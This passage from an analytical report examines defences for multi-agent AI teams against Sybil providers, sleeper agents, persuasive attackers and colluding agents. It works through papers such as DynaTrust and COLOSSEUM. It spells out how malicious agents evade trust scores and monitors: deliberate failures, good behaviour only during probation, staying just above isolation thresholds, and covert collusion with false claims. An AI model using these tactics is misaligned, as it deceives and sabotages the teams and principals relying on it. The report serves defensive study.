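| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Summed | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating predicts buyers' choices about as well as counting co-users, the standard method in online shops, and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The high price of first place under the simple count of buyers makes that count look harder to manipulate than it is, because a place in the top ten costs only $848. The table uses payments plus fees as weights. The amplified rating reached 23.6 per cent with logarithmic weights and 25.5 per cent when it counted the days on which a buyer had paid a provider.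 Forging a long history of payment days costs little money but takes a long time.

The costs are lower for the most attractive targets. One buyer accounted for $12,612 of the total spending, yet an attacker could reach first place with that buyer for $291, or 2.3 per cent of that amount. The attacker also receives real services for its money, and if it can use or resell them, the net cost of the attack is lower than the figure in the table.

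Ramji and colleagues worked out the cost of only one fake provider. Anduin computes each provider's rating separately, so an attacker that has paid for its fake buyers could apparently have them pay ten fake providers instead of one. All ten would get the same high score, and the extra nine would cost only transaction fees. That may be worse than one fake provider in first place for a buyer who compares the top few names.

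The proof also does not cover a provider that serves real customers well and then cheats them. It assumes that an honest buyer's payment reflects good service, and none of the three ratings includes complaints. If the customs agent takes the purchasing team's money and files a false declaration, the payment still counts in the agent's favour until it falls outside the 90-day window. A dissatisfied customer can only decline to pay again. In 51 per cent of the buyer–provider pairs, the buyer had paid only once, and the record does not show whether that buyer was disappointed.

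Popularity may be a poor guide to quality in any case. Chard and colleagues had a language model assess about 15,000 comments by 5,000 agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Each agent's average assessment barely correlated with its karma, the site's measure of popularity (*r* = 0.02). Comments are very different from paid services, but the test of Anduin measured only which provider buyers chose, not whether they chose well.

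Anduin gives a new provider no rating, even if the provider is honest. It leaves the provider off a buyer's list until one of that buyer's co-users has paid it, and the test included only providers with at least two customers. Starting without a rating discourages whitewashing, because a new identity loses everything the old one had earned. But the customs agent's first customers would have to find it some other way. If its owner were in a hurry, they could also buy from the port-data service through a second account and pay the customs agent from that account, which is the method an attacker would use and would cost the same.

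Anduin can't rate providers for a new buyer, because a team that has never paid for a service through x402 gives it no starting point. One payment is enough to produce a first list, and Ramji and colleagues suggest choosing that first provider from a curated catalogue.

### A separate reputation for each skill

A customs agent that has never filed a declaration may still have a long record of freight quotes. Xia and Wang examined whether such a record should count. They give each agent a separate score for each skill and let related skills lend each other evidence. If agent *i* has done *n*<sub>*ij*</sub> jobs in skill *j* with an average result of *o*<sub>*ij*</sub>, its score for skill *k* is

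trust(*i*, *k*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W*<sub>*kj*</sub>*n*<sub>*ij*</sub>*o*<sub>*ij*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *W*<sub>*kj*</sub>*n*<sub>*ij*</sub>.

The weight *W*<sub>*kj*</sub> is 1 for the skill itself, β for a related skill and 0 for an unrelated one. With β = 0.1, an agent that succeeded in one of two customs jobs and all 20 freight jobs scores (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) = 0.75 for customs work.

Borrowing helps when agents differ a lot, their skills are related and each has done few jobs. Xia and Wang measure the benefit by "regret", the gap in true ability between the best agent for a task and the one the system picks. In a simulation where each agent had done one job per skill, borrowing reduced regret from 0.176 to 0.107. They also analysed published results of 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate apps for tasks such as phone calls, notes and payments. The best single agent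 succeeded in 48.8 per cent of tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app raised this to 54.2 per cent.

Xia and Wang then added a simulated attacker to the AppWorld data. It had a perfect record with the notes app and had never tried a phone task. Honest agents' results on the two apps were closely correlated, so borrowing between them seemed reasonable. The system sent all phone tasks to the attacker, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. A single notes task was enough. If an agent has no phone record and *B* perfect notes tasks, its score for phone tasks is

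β*B* · 1/(β*B*) = 1,

whatever the values of *B* and β. The defender can't stop this attack by reducing β or by limiting how many notes tasks count. Nor did it help to estimate from the data how much each pair of skills should share, because the skills really were related among honest agents.

Only one of the tested defences worked. It reduced the attacker's gain to zero by not borrowing reputation from other skills when an agent has no direct record in the skill required. An attacker can get around this by failing one phone task on purpose, which gives it a direct record. After one such failure, the attacker needed 64 perfect notes tasks to win the phone work again. After two, 64 were not enough, but the formula implies that 128 would have been. The number of notes tasks needed therefore grows only in proportion to the number of deliberate failures, and notes tasks take little effort.

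The attack takes so little work partly because the formula has no prior. The beta score has one, since every agent starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure. If borrowed successes were added to these with a weight of 0.1, one notes task would raise the attacker's score from 0.5 to 0.52, and the attacker would need 80 such tasks to reach 0.9. Xia and Wang did not test this variant. It would not stop a patient attacker, but it would let an honest agent new to a skill benefit from related experience, which the rule against borrowing prevents.

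The method also requires results that a program can check. A program can check whether a phone call went through, but a customs agent's wrong tariff code may not be found until an audit two years later. Until then, the agent's record would consist of customers' opinions, and an attacker can fake any number of those using Sybil identities.

### Trust ledgers and trust snapshots

Ko and colleagues propose a trust ledger for teams whose membership changes. Each agent would run a small neural network that updates its trust in every teammate based on their errors, their rule violations and the consistency of their messages. Agents with low scores would go into quarantine, and agents with high scores would get priority or even lead the team for a while. Training would reward the ledger for completed tasks, with a bonus for blocking anomalies. For newcomers, Ko and colleagues suggest signed "trust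 snapshots", which would let an agent bring its reputation to a new team without revealing the logs behind it.

The snapshots would have most of the weaknesses of other references. The owner of the customs agent could sign several favorable ones under different names. The owner also decides which snapshots to show and would leave out any from a customer it had cheated. Because the logs stay private, the team could not check whether a score of 0.95 came from customs declarations or from easier work.

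A partial remedy, suggested by the flow-based ratings, is to let a snapshot count for no more than the team's own trust in its signer. The team could also require each snapshot to include the skill and the number of jobs, and ignore credit earned in other skills until the agent has done some customs work.

The ledger's quarantine could limit the evidence it learns from. Chard and colleagues simulated agents that always gave wrong answers and compared ways of choosing partners. When agents chose at random or in proportion to trust, the trust scores identified the bad agents almost perfectly (F1 of 1.00 and 0.94). When agents dealt only with partners above a fixed level of trust and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because the excluded agents received no more requests and so produced no more evidence. Under such a rule, a newcomer wrongly put in quarantine would have no way to show that it was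 trustworthy. The training bonus for blocking anomalies might make such mistakes more common, since an honest newcomer that behaves in unfamiliar ways can easily look anomalous.

Small teams are also more vulnerable to false ratings. In the same simulations, malicious agents that gave everyone else the worst rating did little damage while they were a clear minority, but as they approached half of the raters, the system began to mark nearly all honest agents as untrustworthy. Among a thousand raters, reaching that point would take hundreds of malicious agents. The purchasing team will have only four members once the customs agent joins, so if that agent is malicious, it would need only one accomplice to make up half the team.

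Snapshots would be most useful if they came from companies that the three firms already deal with. The customs agent may well have no such snapshots, in which case the team would still have to choose a starting score for it.

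## Tracking trust in a team of coding agents

The purchasing team could give the customs agent a high starting score, watch what it does, and lower the score if it misbehaves. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, built such a defence for sleeper agents already inside a team, and tested it on teams of agents that write software together. A sleeper in such a team starts sending its colleagues harmful instructions or code once its trigger appears.

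### From an instruction to a trust score

DynaTrust checks every instruction that one agent sends to another:

1. A small language model, the fast auditor, estimates how likely the instruction is to be malicious. If it is confident that the instruction is harmless, the instruction goes through.
2. Otherwise, DynaTrust forms a jury of team members whose roles fit the subject and whose trust scores are high enough. The jury passes or blocks the instruction.
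3. The outcome raises or lowers the sender's trust score.
4. If the score falls below 0.3, DynaTrust cuts all the sender's connections and puts a copy in its place, with the same role but an empty memory.

Each juror *j* reports a risk between 0 and 1 and its confidence *C*<sub>*j*</sub> in that estimate. A risk above 0.85 counts as a vote to block (*D*<sub>*j*</sub> = 1), and anything lower as a vote to pass (*D*<sub>*j*</sub> = 0). If *T*<sub>*j*</sub> is the juror's own trust score, the risk of an instruction *Q* is

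Risk(*Q*) = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *D*<sub>*j*</sub>*T*<sub>*j*</sub>*C*<sub>*j*</sub> / (Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *T*<sub>*j*</sub>*C*<sub>*j*</sub> + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

For example, two jurors, each with a trust score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.6, vote to block an instruction, and a third with full trust and full confidence votes to pass it. The risk is 0.96/1.96, or 0.49, so the third juror slightly outweighs the other two. Jurors report their own confidence, so a malicious juror can always claim to be certain. The cut-off at 0.85 also discards information, because three jurors who each put the risk at 0.8 produce a total risk of zero.

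The trust score is a variant of the beta score, which estimates reliability from an agent's good and bad outcomes. DynaTrust adds up good evidence in α and bad evidence in β:

α<sub>new</sub> = α + ω*r*,  β<sub>new</sub> = β + ωΨ(1 − *r*),  trust = α/(α + β).

Here *r* is 1 for a safe instruction and 0 for an unsafe one. The factor ω is larger for critical tasks, and the penalty Ψ, which is much greater than 1, makes unsafe instructions count more than safe ones. Li and colleagues give no value for Ψ, although it largely determines how long a sleeper can stay.

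For example, suppose Ψ = 10, ω = 1, and a new agent starts at full trust (α = 1, β = 0). If it sends 20 safe instructions before its first attack, its score falls below 0.3 on its fifth attack. If it sends 50 safe instructions first, its score falls below 0.3 on its twelfth. A longer good record therefore lets a sleeper attack more times before DynaTrust removes it. A sleeper can stay indefinitely if it keeps doing enough honest work. If one instruction in six is an attack, its score settles at 5/(5 + 10), or about 0.33, which is above 0.3.

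### What DynaTrust achieved

Li and colleagues tested DynaTrust in four frameworks for building agent teams (CAMEL, AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev). They ran each framework with five models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3. The honest work came from HumanEval, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The attacks came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests, and there were five programming tasks for every attack. These are the averages over all 20 combinations:

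| Defence | Attacks blocked | Programming tasks completed | Harmless tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 85.4% | – |
| Immediate isolation | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| DynaTrust | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

Immediate isolation cuts off an agent after a single failed check. The first column excludes the roughly 7 per cent of attacks that the underlying model refused by itself.

In a workload of 500 programming tasks and 100 attacks, immediate isolation would stop two or three more attacks than DynaTrust but complete 92 fewer tasks. Immediate isolation is better only if a successful attack does more harm than about 38 completed tasks do good. With 99 tasks for every attack, the break-even point would be about 760 tasks. A fine for a false customs declaration might exceed the profit on 38 routine orders, but perhaps not on 760, so how quickly to isolate an agent depends on how common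 attacks are.

Li and colleagues also tested parts of DynaTrust separately. The fast auditor alone blocked 4 to 9 per cent of attacks. The jury alone blocked 29 to 50 per cent and wrongly flagged 10 to 22 per cent of harmless tasks. Auditor and jury together, without the trust history, blocked 75 to 88 per cent, and adding the history raised this to between 85 and 99 per cent. It's unclear why adding the auditor to the jury helps so much, since the auditor's main purpose is to reduce the jury's work. One possible reason is that attacks stopped by isolation also count as blocked, and the jury alone may not have isolated any agents.

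Some of the published figures disagree. The abstract reports a gain of 41.7 per cent over AgentShield, an earlier defence, but the averages are 92.4 per cent for DynaTrust and 48.7 per cent for AgentShield, a gain of 43.7 percentage points, or about 90 per cent in relative terms. The text gives a blocking rate above 86 per cent in every setting, but a table lists 85.41 per cent for AutoGen with DeepSeek-V3. For ChatDev with GPT-4o-mini, DynaTrust blocked 98.44 per cent of attacks and the model refused 7.91 per cent. These total more than 100 per cent, so they can't be shares of the same set of attacks. The discrepancies don't change which defence came out ahead, but the results are less precise than their decimal places imply.

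The comparison with AgentShield is less certain. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe a later version of that system under a new name. The newer version audits the 30 per cent of agents with the most important positions in the network. Three small models check each of these agents' outputs, and if any of them flags a problem, a panel of larger models decides by majority vote. In teams of six workers, one of them malicious, attacks lowered accuracy on questions and maths problems by an average of 21.4 percentage points, and the defence restored 19.8 points. Without an attack, the small models alone raised false alarms in 11 to 13 per cent of cases, and the panel reduced this to 2 to 3 per cent.

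Li and colleagues attribute AgentShield's poor result in their test to its lack of memory. It judges every message separately, so a sleeper can spread an attack over several messages that each look merely ambiguous. This is plausible, but the two groups used different tasks and measures of success, and each tested its own defence. AgentShield's score of 48.7 per cent against sleepers in coding teams is therefore weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

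### The price of patience

In a longer test, Li and colleagues followed one sleeper among the coders through 100 turns that included 20 attacks. Its trust score dropped sharply after attacks at turns 7 and 34, and partly recovered each time as the agent went back to honest work. The score first fell below 0.3 at turn 69, when it reached 0.226 and DynaTrust isolated the agent, 62 turns after the attack at turn 7.

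The jury can block a single instruction without removing its sender, so some of the earlier attacks may have failed. Li and colleagues don't report how many succeeded. Even if the jury stopped every one, the sleeper kept its memory and its connections, so in the purchasing team it could have gone on reading orders.

*DART* (2026), which describes a reputation system for agent teams, shows a similar delay in a simulation with 19 honest agents and three malicious ones. The system took two rounds to quarantine an agent that attacked persistently, but 11 rounds to quarantine one that corrupted 70 per cent of its outputs. It didn't quarantine any honest agents. A more careful agent that corrupted only one output in 20 would presumably last much longer.

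After DynaTrust isolated the coder, its replacement reached a trust score of about 0.95 within three turns and correctly blocked another attack at turn 89. Starting with an empty memory solves the problem if someone had planted false information or instructions in the old agent's memory. But if the backdoor is in the model's weights, a copy running on the same model will have it too. The copy also starts with a clean record, so the team would be whitewashing the agent for the attacker. The purchasing team couldn't copy the customs agent anyway, because the model runs on its owner's server, so it could only ask the same owner for another one.

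### A stranger with full trust

Every agent in DynaTrust starts with a trust score of 1, which is reasonable if one company built the whole team and wants to catch a member that goes wrong later. If strangers can join, it amounts to admitting all of them. The customs agent would join with a higher score than colleagues who had worked honestly for months but had one or two instructions wrongly flagged.

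A new agent could also serve on juries immediately. DynaTrust chooses jurors by expertise, and in a purchasing team the customs agent would be the only expert on tariff codes. The published description of the jury doesn't exclude the sender of the instruction, so the customs agent might vote on its own messages. To use DynaTrust for newcomers, a team would need at least a lower starting score and a rule that keeps them off juries for a while, neither of which Li and colleagues tested.

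The attacks in the tests were also easier to recognise than the ones a purchasing team should expect. AdvBench requests are obviously harmful, but a false tariff code looks just like a correct one, so jurors who don't know customs law have no reason to rate it as risky. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the attacks, and a compressed version of the same model served as the fast auditor. Attacks written by a different or more capable model might get past the auditor more often.

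Li and colleagues acknowledge that the jury works only if most of the chosen experts are honest, and that a coordinated group in one field could protect its members by vouching for each other. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) describes a defence whose mathematical guarantee requires a similar assumption. Several agents answer the same subtask, and the system picks the answer that agrees best with a large enough group of the others. This works if malicious agents are a minority and the honest ones usually give good answers. The purchasing team can't use it for tariff codes, because it has no other answers to compare with the customs agent's.

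### Scoring each message

DynaTrust has other agents judge whether a message is harmful. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead look at how a language model processes the message. They score the message on factual accuracy, logical consistency, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of language.

A language model has many attention heads, small units that determine how strongly each part of a text influences what the model produces next. Llama 3.1 8B, the model that He and colleagues used, has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers. For a message of *n* tokens, they measure the attention of head *h* in layer *l* as

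*A*<sub>*l*,*h*</sub> = (*a*<sub>1</sub> · *a*<sub>2</sub> · … · *a*<sub>*n*</sub>)<sup>1/*n*</sup>,

where *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight that the head gives to token *i*. Averaging over the layers leaves 32 numbers, one for each head. Six simple classifiers turn these numbers into probabilities that the message is faulty on each dimension. To train the classifiers, He and colleagues put together more than 20,000 messages, most of them with exactly one kind of fault. If any of the six probabilities exceeds its threshold, the system withholds the message.

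The method needs only the text of the message and a model that the team runs itself, so the team could use it on an agent that stays on its owner's server. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) proposes watching each agent's internal activity for unusual patterns, which would require the cooperation of the customs agent's owner.

He and colleagues tested the method mostly on teams of four to six agents with four kinds of attack. It caught between 77 and 90 per cent of malicious messages and flagged 7 to 10 per cent of messages in runs without an attack. A language model asked to rate each message on the six dimensions caught 50 to 68 per cent of malicious messages. In one attack, an intruder rewrote messages so that the team would refuse its task. On physics questions, with all agents connected to each other, this attack succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time without the filter and 23.5 per cent with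 it. Another attack put errors into an agent's answers and raised the share of wrong final answers from 39.6 to 74.5 per cent. The filter reduced that share to 49.1 per cent.

The filter also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. He and colleagues report a loss of less than 2 per cent, but in their results the error rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 28.7 to 32.8 per cent.

For the customs agent, factual accuracy matters most, since a message with a false tariff code can still be clear, relevant and well written. Of the six dimensions, the classifier was weakest on this one. It caught 91 per cent of factual errors but also flagged a third of the messages that had none. He and colleagues therefore send doubtful cases to a second model that can search the web. Searching would help with a well-known product, but classifying an unusual machine part may take a specialist.

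The system also keeps a record for each agent and removes it if more than 80 per cent of its messages over the last 20 queries were flagged. In the tests, this rule removed every malicious agent and no honest ones. An honest agent with a false-alarm rate of 7 to 10 per cent has practically no chance of reaching the threshold, but an agent that lied in half of its messages would probably have a little under half of them flagged and would never reach it either. He and colleagues expect the records to expose agents that build up trust before they attack, but they didn't test this.

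### An agent that never changes its mind

A malicious agent can also do damage by arguing. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied how one agent that never gives way shifts the opinion of a whole team. They borrowed a model from research on human groups, the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Let *b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) be agent *i*'s opinion after *t* rounds of discussion, for example the probability it assigns to a certain tariff code, and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> its opinion before the discussion. Then

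*b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = γ*s*<sub>*i*</sub> + (1 − γ)α*b*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t*) + (1 − γ)(1 − α)Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ij*</sub>*b*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*).

The first term pulls the agent back to its original opinion, the second keeps it near its current one, and the third draws it towards its colleagues. The weight *w*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the trust that agent *i* has in agent *j*. (Here α measures resistance to persuasion and has nothing to do with DynaTrust's α.)

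If the honest agents have no lasting attachment to their original opinions (γ = 0), a single agent that never moves will eventually convert all of them. Each round brings them a little closer to it, and nothing pulls them back. A low trust weight only makes this slower. If they have some attachment, the discussion settles on a compromise, and the attacker's share of the result depends on its position, on the trust it receives and on how open the others are to influence. Abedini and colleagues combine γ and α into one measure of openness:

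ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α)/(1 − (1 − γ)α).

For a team of *N* agents who all talk to each other and give the attacker a trust weight of *w*, the attacker's share of the average final opinion is

1/*N* + (*N* − 1)*w*ψ / (*N*(1 − ψ(1 − *w*))).

With four agents, equal trust (*w* = 1/3) and ψ = 0.5, this comes to 44 per cent. If all messages pass through a central agent and the attacker is one of the others, its share is 35 per cent. If the attacker is the central agent, its share is 1/*N* + (*N* − 1)ψ/*N*, or 62.5 per cent. The last formula doesn't contain *w* because the other agents hear only from the central agent. The purchasing team should therefore not let a newcomer coordinate the others, however closely it tracks the newcomer's trust score.

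The experiments produced the same order. Teams of six agents spent ten rounds discussing multiple-choice questions about common sense and choosing software tools. One agent, the attacker, was told to defend a wrong answer and rebut all objections. Abedini and colleagues counted how often the attacker turned an honest agent's correct answer into a wrong one, using only questions that the honest agents all got right without an attacker. Across six language models, the rate was 65 per cent when the attacker was at the centre, 33 per cent when all the agents talked to each other, and 24 per cent when the attacker was at the edge.

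This seems to contradict *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, in which a saboteur hardly affected a team's ranking. The tasks may explain the difference. A team can easily average away a saboteur's recommendation of the worst possible ranking, but a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can look reasonable. The attackers here were also explicitly told to sound persuasive.

Making the honest agents more stubborn protects them but makes it harder for them to agree. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried lowering the trust weight of unreliable agents. In one version, all agents first answer ten questions whose answers the team's operator knows. An agent's trust is the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent correct gives 0.64. This value then stays fixed. The other agents see it next to each of the agent's messages and are told to follow trusted colleagues over a simple majority. A second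 version also tests agents on a random fifth of the later questions and adjusts their trust.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers that the attacker overturned. The "open" attacker gives wrong answers from the start, and the "patient" one answers the first ten questions correctly.

| Model | Open attacker, no defence | Open attacker, fixed trust | Patient attacker, fixed trust | Patient attacker, random checks |
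|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

A fixed trust score is much worse than no score against an attacker that behaves well during the trial. The attacker gets full marks while its honest colleagues make occasional mistakes, so it ends up with the highest score and the team follows it. Abedini and colleagues call this the worst case because it assumes that the attacker knows when the trial takes place. That assumption is realistic for a newcomer, since any agent that has just joined a team can guess that it is on probation.

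Random checks undo most of the damage, although in three of the five models the patient attacker still did better than an open attacker did against an undefended team. Someone also has to run the tests and set the scores for everyone. The purchasing team has three principals and no single operator, so the firms would have to give one of them this job or do it jointly.

The team could test the customs agent by mixing past shipments with known tariff codes into its live orders, so that the agent can't tell which are which. The team would lower its trust in the agent after each wrong answer. This would expose an agent that had become unreliable in general but, like the trial before admission, could miss one that falsifies codes for a single importer. Abedini and colleagues mention attackers who target only a few decisions as a problem for future work.

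## Collusion among admitted agents

Trust scores and message filters mostly judge agents one at a time. Suppose the customs agent recommends an insurance agent, the purchasing team admits it too, and the same owner runs both. Each can take actions that look harmless in isolation, confirm the other's claims, and vote for the other when the team checks a message. This is collusion, in which some members of a team coordinate towards a goal that harms the team's stated one.

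In 2024, Motwani and colleagues studied how agents can hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined a single attack on Hugging Face.

### Measuring collusion by its results

Honest agents also make plans together, so it is hard to recognise collusion from conversations alone. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what a team achieved with what it could have achieved, which is possible because every outcome has a known score. The agents divide up software tickets, schedule hospital patients or arrange meetings. They exchange messages for several rounds before each commits to its actions.

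A small example with invented figures shows how the measure works. Four agents on the purchasing team have five paperwork jobs to share out. Each agent takes one job, so one stays undone. The table gives the points each agent would earn for the team. An agent that picks a job another agent has taken earns nothing.

| Agent | Deliveries | Invoices | Supplier survey | Customs records | Damage claims |
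|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negotiation | 2 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Customs | 8 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Insurance | 1 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The best joint result is 9 + 8 + 6 + 6 = 29 points, with the supplier survey left undone. No other division can score higher, because each of the four jobs goes to the agent that does it best and the survey is worth at most 5 points.

Suppose the customs and insurance agents collude. The customs agent takes deliveries (8 points instead of 6) and the insurance agent takes invoices (7 points instead of 6). They also tell the others that somebody has already finished the supplier survey. The negotiation agent therefore settles for damage claims (2 points) and the freight agent for customs records (1 point). The team gets 18 points, 11 fewer than it could have scored.

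An agent's regret is what it lost by not making its best available choice, with everyone else's choices held fixed:

δ<sub>*i*</sub> = max<sub>*x*</sub> *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*, others' choices) − *r*<sub>*i*</sub>(actual choices),

where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the agent's reward and *x* runs over its options. The survey was in fact still open. The negotiation agent could have had 5 points and got 2, so its regret is 3. The freight agent could have had 2 and got 1, so its regret is 1. Neither colluder could have done better. Nakamura and colleagues define the coalition advantage as

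average regret of the other members − average regret of the colluders,

which here is 2 − 0 = 2. ("Coalition" is their word for the colluding group.)

The coalition advantage can be zero even when colluders lower the team's score. If the colluders had taken the same two jobs without lying about the survey, the negotiation agent would have done the survey for 5 points and the freight agent would still have earned 1. The team would have had 21 points, 8 below the best result. But each agent would have taken the best option left to it, so all four regrets would be zero, and so would the coalition advantage. An honest team with 29 points also scores zero. The coalition advantage therefore has to be read together with the team's overall loss, which Nakamura and colleagues also report. The problem may be milder in their ticket task, where a duplicate choice reduces the reward but doesn't cancel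 it.

A language model, GPT-5.4, also reads the messages and rates the signs of collusion from 0 to 5. Three people rated 36 of the same transcripts, and the model agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did.

### A private channel without instructions to collude

In the main test, all the agents shared a public channel, and two chosen at random also had a private one. Nobody told these two to collude or hinted that they should. Nakamura and colleagues ran this test on 19 models and compared each model's results with and without the private channel. In a second version, they told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

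| Change compared with a public channel only | No instruction to collude | Told to maximise the pair's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% (11 of 19 models) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |
| Judge's score rose by at least one point | 10.53% (2 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

A rise in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence that the private channel had an effect, because about half the models would show some rise by chance even if it made no difference. A fair coin gives 11 or more heads in 19 tosses about 32 per cent of the time, and 15 or more about 1 per cent of the time.

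The significance tests in the paper's appendix agree with this. Without an instruction to collude, the coalition advantage rose by an average of 0.31, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative. The judge's score rose by 0.51, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The private channel thus changed what the agents wrote, but there is no clear evidence that it changed their actions. In the main text, Nakamura and colleagues interpret the counts in the table as a sign of hidden collusion, meaning collusive actions without collusive talk. In the appendix, they describe the effect as mainly on communication, which fits the tests better.

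GPT-4.1 mini may be an exception. Nakamura and colleagues ran it 50 times with and without the channel, and its coalition advantage was 2.18 higher with the channel (interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had picked this model because it stood out in the first test, and they call the result exploratory.

Even the change in the conversations may reflect normal cooperation. In one published example, an agent privately claims a high-priority job and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicating work. An honest agent could have written the same message in public. On one version of the judge's scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation.

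The private channel also lets the pair exchange more messages, which may help them plan better than the other agents. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. Giving the same pair an extra channel that everyone can read would help distinguish the two explanations.

The results with the instruction are more worrying for the purchasing team, because an owner who runs both the customs and insurance agents can tell them to favour each other. Most of the models tested did so to some extent when told to.

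### Which colluders succeed

The hospital task shows that the effect of collusion depends heavily on the colluders' roles. Most agents run a single department, such as radiology or surgery, and one agent, the provisioner, distributes supplies among the hospitals. Nakamura and colleagues told some agents to increase their own reward and others to damage the overall result, even if this lowered their own reward. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is the best possible result.

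When the colluding group included the provisioner and pursued its own reward, its members' average regret was only 0.02 to 0.08. The hospitals' overall regret stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for an honest team, so anyone who watched only the overall results would not have noticed the collusion. Groups made up only of departments had much less control, and their own regret was 0.20 to 0.32 when they tried to benefit covertly.

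The provisioner also made sabotage more effective. With it, saboteurs raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.30. Without it, regret reached 0.13 to 0.20 with OpenAI's models and only 0.07 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. This is a reason to restrict powerful roles, especially when several newcomers arrive together.

It is less clear how much persuasion helps. In the ticket task, the colluders tried three tactics: presenting a poor choice as good for the other agent, claiming authority, and offering to trade favours. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that persuasion generally works and that misleading advice works most reliably. But across the 27 combinations of three tactics, three models and three network layouts, the colluders' average regret fell in only 13. In the other 14 it rose, in the worst case to 2.77 times its previous level, because both colluders went for the same job. Each average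 comes from only five runs, so much of this variation may be due to chance.

Some colluders agreed on a plan and then didn't carry it out, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Kimi K2 agents plotted in their messages but gained little. To test whether other agents had taken the good jobs first, the researchers let the colluders choose before everyone else. The colluders still gained little, which suggests that better jobs were open and they failed to take them. A plain request to maximise the pair's reward gave the colluders a larger advantage than detailed instructions to deceive and manipulate the others.

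The purchasing team would miss a plot of this kind if it looked only at results. Reading only the messages would lead it to overestimate the damage. It would still have good reason to worry, because the owner could replace the model with one that better follows its own plans.

### Auditing the channel and verifying claims

Nakamura and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, a language model read the private channel and posted a report on the public one whenever it found the two agents, which had been instructed to collude, dividing up tasks between themselves. Over 40 pairs of runs, this audit reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The 95 per cent interval for the reduction runs from 0.71 to 6.06, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

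This auditor would also flag many innocent conversations, because it is instructed to report any private agreement about who takes which task, even one that affects no one else. It would report two honest agents who privately divide tasks to avoid duplicate work. A team could accept these false alarms if a report leads only to a closer look, but not if it leads straight to expulsion.

The team must also be able to read the channel. The customs and insurance agents could exchange messages on their owner's server, which the purchasing team can't access. The team can forbid private conversations on its own systems, but this won't stop two agents with the same owner from coordinating elsewhere.

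The other remedy dealt with false claims. In the meeting task, colluders told everyone that the same colleague was away all week. The more colluders repeated the claim, the more the other agents believed it, although this harmed the schedules less than it harmed the accuracy of the agents' beliefs. When each colluder lied about a different colleague, fewer agents believed the lies, but the schedules got worse.

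Nakamura and colleagues then showed all agents a tamper-proof record of the colleague's true availability. The number of agents that accepted the false claim fell from 8 of 40 to 0 of 40, although the colluders kept sending about as many misleading messages. With only 40 cases, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

In the paperwork example, this would have protected the negotiation agent, which could have looked at the job list and seen that the survey was still open. It works whenever the team has a reliable record to consult, but there is no such record for the tariff code of an unusual machine part.

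### Finding the group to audit

Nakamura and colleagues knew which agents were colluding because they had chosen them. Calculating the coalition advantage requires deciding first which members belong to the suspected group. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest pairs will flag about two pairs on average in a team where nobody colludes. Ten agents can form 1,012 groups of two to nine members, and testing all of them would produce many more false positives.

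A team looking for collusion could start with pairs of agents that share a principal, or where one joined on the other's recommendation. It would then check the customs and insurance agents first, if it knew they had the same owner. This wouldn't help if the owner had registered the two agents under different names.

The experiments differ from the purchasing team's situation in other ways. Most of the teams used the same model for all their members, whereas newcomers from different owners will often run on different ones. It isn't obvious whether that makes collusion harder. The tasks ended after one round of decisions, so the colluders had no chance to build trust over many orders or to hide a harm that appears only months later. Calculating regret also required the value of every possible outcome, which a real purchasing team will rarely know.

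### An attack in two harmless halves

Even without a known score for every outcome, a team could have a monitor check each action and block suspicious ones. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that such monitoring can work very well against one malicious agent but fail against two. ORBIT is a set of tools for testing attacks and defences on teams of agents. In its most informative experiment, several agents fixed different bugs in the same codebase, and some also had secret instructions to insert a security hole.

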